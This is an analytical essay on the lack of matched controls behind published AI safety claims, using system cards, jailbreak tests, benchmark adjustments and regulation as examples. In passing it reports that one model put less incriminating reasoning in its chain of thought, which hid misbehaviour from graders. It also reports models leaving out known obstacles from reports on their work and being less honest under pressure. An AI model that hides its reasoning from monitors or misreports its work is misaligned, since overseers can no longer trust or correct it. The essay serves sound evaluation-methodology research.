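Imbens and Xu recommend placebo tests, which apply the same analysis to an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. LaLonde had already run one on the men's earnings from 1975, before the training. The survey and adjustments that produced the apparent loss of $8,067 also produced an apparent loss of $7,624 in 1975, so nearly all of the difference was there before the programme could have caused it.

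Safety researchers could check a regression that estimates a post-training method's effect by replacing the finished models' safety scores with those of their base models. The method can't have affected the base models' scores, because those models existed before it was applied. If the regression still estimates a 4-point gain, the models trained with the method probably started from safer bases. The test works only where developers have released the base models, and it can't detect differences in the rest of post-training.

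## Why do published safety claims often lack matched controls?

For commercial models, outsiders seldom get the base models needed for a placebo test or the control arm needed for an ablation. They do get a system card, a document in which the developer outlines how it trained a new model and reports the model's test results. The developer may credit a training method with a gain, but the evidence is often a comparison with its previous product.

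### A sample of recent claims

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "which we believe reflects the effectiveness of our robustness training". Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so this comparison doesn't hold the base model fixed.

Other recent results also compare products. Anthropic reports fewer failed and borderline answers about election integrity from Claude Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8. It also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's next card, which compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra.

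In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) examined how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages. As one check, they trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 instruction examples. One copy also received 20,000 safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary ones. A judge model then compared the two copies' answers to harmless questions that sound sensitive.

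| Model | Result | Compared with | Kept the same in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, up from 59% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing by design |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fewer failed and borderline answers on elections | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing by design |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Less honest under pressure | Recent Claude models | Nothing by design |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests | GPT-6 Astra | Nothing by design |
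| Qwen3-8B with safety data | Judge preferred the other copy's English answers 57.9% of the time | Copy without safety data | Base model, number of examples and all other training |

This small sample, from two companies and one academic team, can't show how common missing controls are. Only the last row isolates the effect of safety training, and the team trained each copy only once, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The Astra row needs a control because OpenAI credits a method for the result, but the three middle rows only compare products and don't need one.

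### What the Astra comparisons include

Astra's jailbreak score depends partly on how OpenAI built the test, which uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to score badly.

A test built from attacks that broke an old model can show a safety gain where there is none. Suppose 200 of 1,000 possible attacks work on the old model, 200 work on the new one, and 120 work on both. The models are equally safe, but on a test made of the 200 attacks that break the old model, the old model refuses none and the new one refuses 80, or 40%. Chang and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs fail on noticeably different jailbreaks, so a new base model would probably resist some of the old attacks even without new robustness training. Developers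 could measure how many by running a control arm on the new base model without that training.

OpenAI had an attacker that it had not used in training write half of the prompts, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to resist one attacker's style. Astra also improved in a second test, where the attackers adapted to each model over several turns. These results are good evidence that Astra is the more robust product, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new training.

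Another of Astra's gains may be partly due to graders seeing less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra than with Sol. Graders assigned these flags by judging the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. A control arm wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a safety method could teach a model to write less revealing reasoning.

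### The cost of a second run

Yoon and colleagues describe training full models with and without safety alignment as "prohibitively expensive". That is surely true for a university team, but for a large developer the cost depends on the stage of training at which the method is applied.

Going by the timings for Olmo 3, a control arm for a post-training method would have added at most 9 days to a total of about 56. A control for a change in the pretraining data would have roughly doubled the total. Companies with the largest models may spend a bigger share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which case a post-training control would add proportionally more than it would have for Olmo 3.

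Cost is a good explanation for missing pretraining controls but a weaker one for missing post-training controls. A company can also reduce the cost by running the experiment on a smaller model, as OpenAI did for the controlled pair that Yuan and colleagues published.

Developers do publish controlled comparisons when they can switch a safeguard off for free. OpenAI tested models on simulated office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. These are the shares of tasks with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment:

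| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Giving Sol the policy lowered its rate by 10.8 points. Nothing else changed, so this estimates the effect of the policy alone. Replacing Sol with Astra lowered the rate by 15.4 points without the policy but by only 5.0 with it, and both figures combine the effects of every difference between the two models. Users get the policy by default, so the 5.0-point reduction is more relevant to them.

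### Many changes in one release

A developer preparing a release wants to include every change that seems to help, so it has little reason to finish a version that leaves just one out. OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra at every stage of training, including lessons on its behaviour guidelines, common sense for agents, and resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. Even testing these components one at a time would require an extra version of the model for each.

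Developers can also change a model and the product around it at the same time. For users under 18, OpenAI built new protections into Astra's post-training and ran the tests with its protections for that age group in place. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, malicious instructions hidden in outside content succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The tested version of Astra had its safeguards enabled, so the gap may include their effect as well as that of training.

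Developers also change their models in response to test results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of the GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A regression across released models could make such an adjustment look harmful, because developers would use it mostly on models that had tested badly. The developer can avoid this error by keeping the unadjusted version and testing both.

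### Access to checkpoints and data

Outside researchers generally have no version of a released model trained without safety data, so they have to build substitutes. Yoon and colleagues point out that companies don't publish their safety data either. A substitute trained without safety data may differ from the released model in other ways.

Yoon and colleagues' two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base avoid this problem, but they show the effect of a different intervention from the one in Qwen's released models. The safety examples were all in English and followed the published recipe for Olmo 3, since Qwen's own was not available. In Chinese, the judge preferred the copy without safety data 41.5% of the time. The team's estimate for the released Qwen3-32B, which relied on a substitute, was 55.6%. They think the released model had much more safety training in Chinese, though the two models also differ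 in size.

Even the older product in a comparison may have changed since launch. OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A reader who doesn't know the exact checkpoints can't repeat the comparison or work out what changed between them.

Companies sometimes give selected testers more than the finished product. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied variants of a single checkpoint with different safeguards. One had the outer biological classifiers switched off, and another had no biological safeguards in either the model or the surrounding system. SecureBio found that an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although every variant with full production safeguards refused them. Testing only the finished product would have missed this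 weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers.

Two products can also form a matched pair. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. An organisation with access to both could measure the effect of those safeguards, but Anthropic limits Mythos to approved organisations.

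These examples show that a company can share a comparison version without releasing it to the public. It could give auditors the control arm of a training experiment in the same way. A model without safeguards could be dangerous, which is a reasonable argument against full publication, but it doesn't rule out sharing the model with auditors.

### Tests that serve a release decision

Most tests in a system card are mainly meant to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on difficult conversations without the outer safeguards to make sure that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". If the bar is at most 10% harmful answers and the model meets it, the decision is the same whether a new method or better data lowered the rate.

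The pre-release testing schedule leaves little time to build a matched control. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Those three weeks are too short to design and train a control arm for a large model, so the developer has to plan it before the release tests begin.

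Comparing a new model with the previous product is much easier than comparing it with a matched control. Both models already exist, customers know the old one, and they can use the result to decide whether to upgrade. The comparison may also show a larger gain. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the gain in safety ratings between the released models was about twice the gain in the controlled pair.

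Ren and colleagues argue that companies present advances in capability as safety progress to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. They see similar incentives for researchers who apply for safety grants, and think that work by well-known safety teams often counts as safety research by default. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. The sample also contains some evidence that public relations isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had become less honest under pressure, and Mowshowitz notes OpenAI's admission that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

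### Is "hold the model constant" a workable norm?

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to an agreement to credit a safety method only after testing it with the model held constant. Early research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs, such as blurred images, used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work drifted towards metrics more closely tied to capability.

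Designers can't control how others use their benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that are too ambiguous to answer and another that supplies the missing information. The designers included the second set for comparison. Its scores have a correlation of 76.8% with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous set. Yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented results from the second set as a measure of safety.

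Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant is common practice in some areas, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data. But they worry that if more capable models automatically score higher on a popular safety benchmark, developers will be under strong pressure to ignore this norm and raise their scores by making models more capable. They would rather build the control into the benchmark. Their example is root mean square calibration error, which drops the part of the Brier score that mostly tracks accuracy.

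OpenAI adjusts for answer length when it uses HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers.

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Adjusted for length | 56.5 | 57.0 | +0.5 |

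The adjustment reverses the order of the two models. It also works for any pair of models, including products from different companies, and needs no extra training. This is an advantage over a norm that every research team has to follow.

But a benchmark can't by itself show which intervention caused a gain. The adjusted score rules out answer length as the reason for the half-point rise, but any other difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could have caused it. The calibration metric has the same limit. Ren and colleagues found that root mean square calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so it changes with post-training even though it is only weakly related to accuracy. If a developer introduced a new calibration method and new preference training together, either could explain a better score.

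A benchmark that controls for capability is most useful for comparing products, where nobody can hold the model constant. Attributing a safety gain to a method still requires a control arm. Ren and colleagues are probably right that a voluntary norm of including one won't survive commercial pressure, which is a reason for journals, auditors or regulators to ask for it.

### What the rules require

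Current rules mostly don't require matched controls. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, on a form that includes an entry for any models the new one depends on. OpenAI states in that entry that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. The rule therefore helps readers notice when a comparison lacks a fixed base model, but it doesn't require developers to run a better comparison.

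The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to train a version of a model without a given safety method. The EU code calls for developers of the most advanced models to report their risk assessments and safety measures to regulators. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

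SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be hard to use against the release notes in the running example. Harmful answers did fall by 5 points, many of those answers may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

These rules understandably don't require a control arm. They mainly concern whether a developer is managing its model's risks, and a regulator can often judge that without knowing which method made the model safer. The lack of a control arm matters more if a regulator wants to recommend a method to other companies or let a developer drop one.

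### What a report should state

For readers to check the claim in the running example, the developer would need to report:

- what the method replaced, which here is the old safety method and not an absence of safety training;
- whether both arms started from the same checkpoint, and which one;
- what else changed between the releases, including the filtered pretraining data, the new fine-tuning examples and the longer reinforcement learning;
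- how much training each arm received, in tokens and steps, and how many settings the developer tried for each;
- how many times it trained each arm, with the result of every run;
- where the test prompts came from (the old release's failures would favour the new one), which grader scored the answers, and which filters and system prompt were active;
- the capability and over-refusal scores of both arms.

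Suppose the developer trains each arm three times on the new base model. The control arm gives harmful answers 12.1%, 13.4% and 13.5% of the time, and the treated arm 9.2%, 10.1% and 10.7%. The averages are 13% and 10%, a difference of 3 points with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 4.7. The developer could then state in the release notes that the rate of harmful answers fell by 5 points between the releases, and that the new method accounts for about 3 of those points.

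Without a control arm, the developer could still report the other changes, the source of the prompts and the test conditions, but it would have to credit the 5 points to the new release as a whole.
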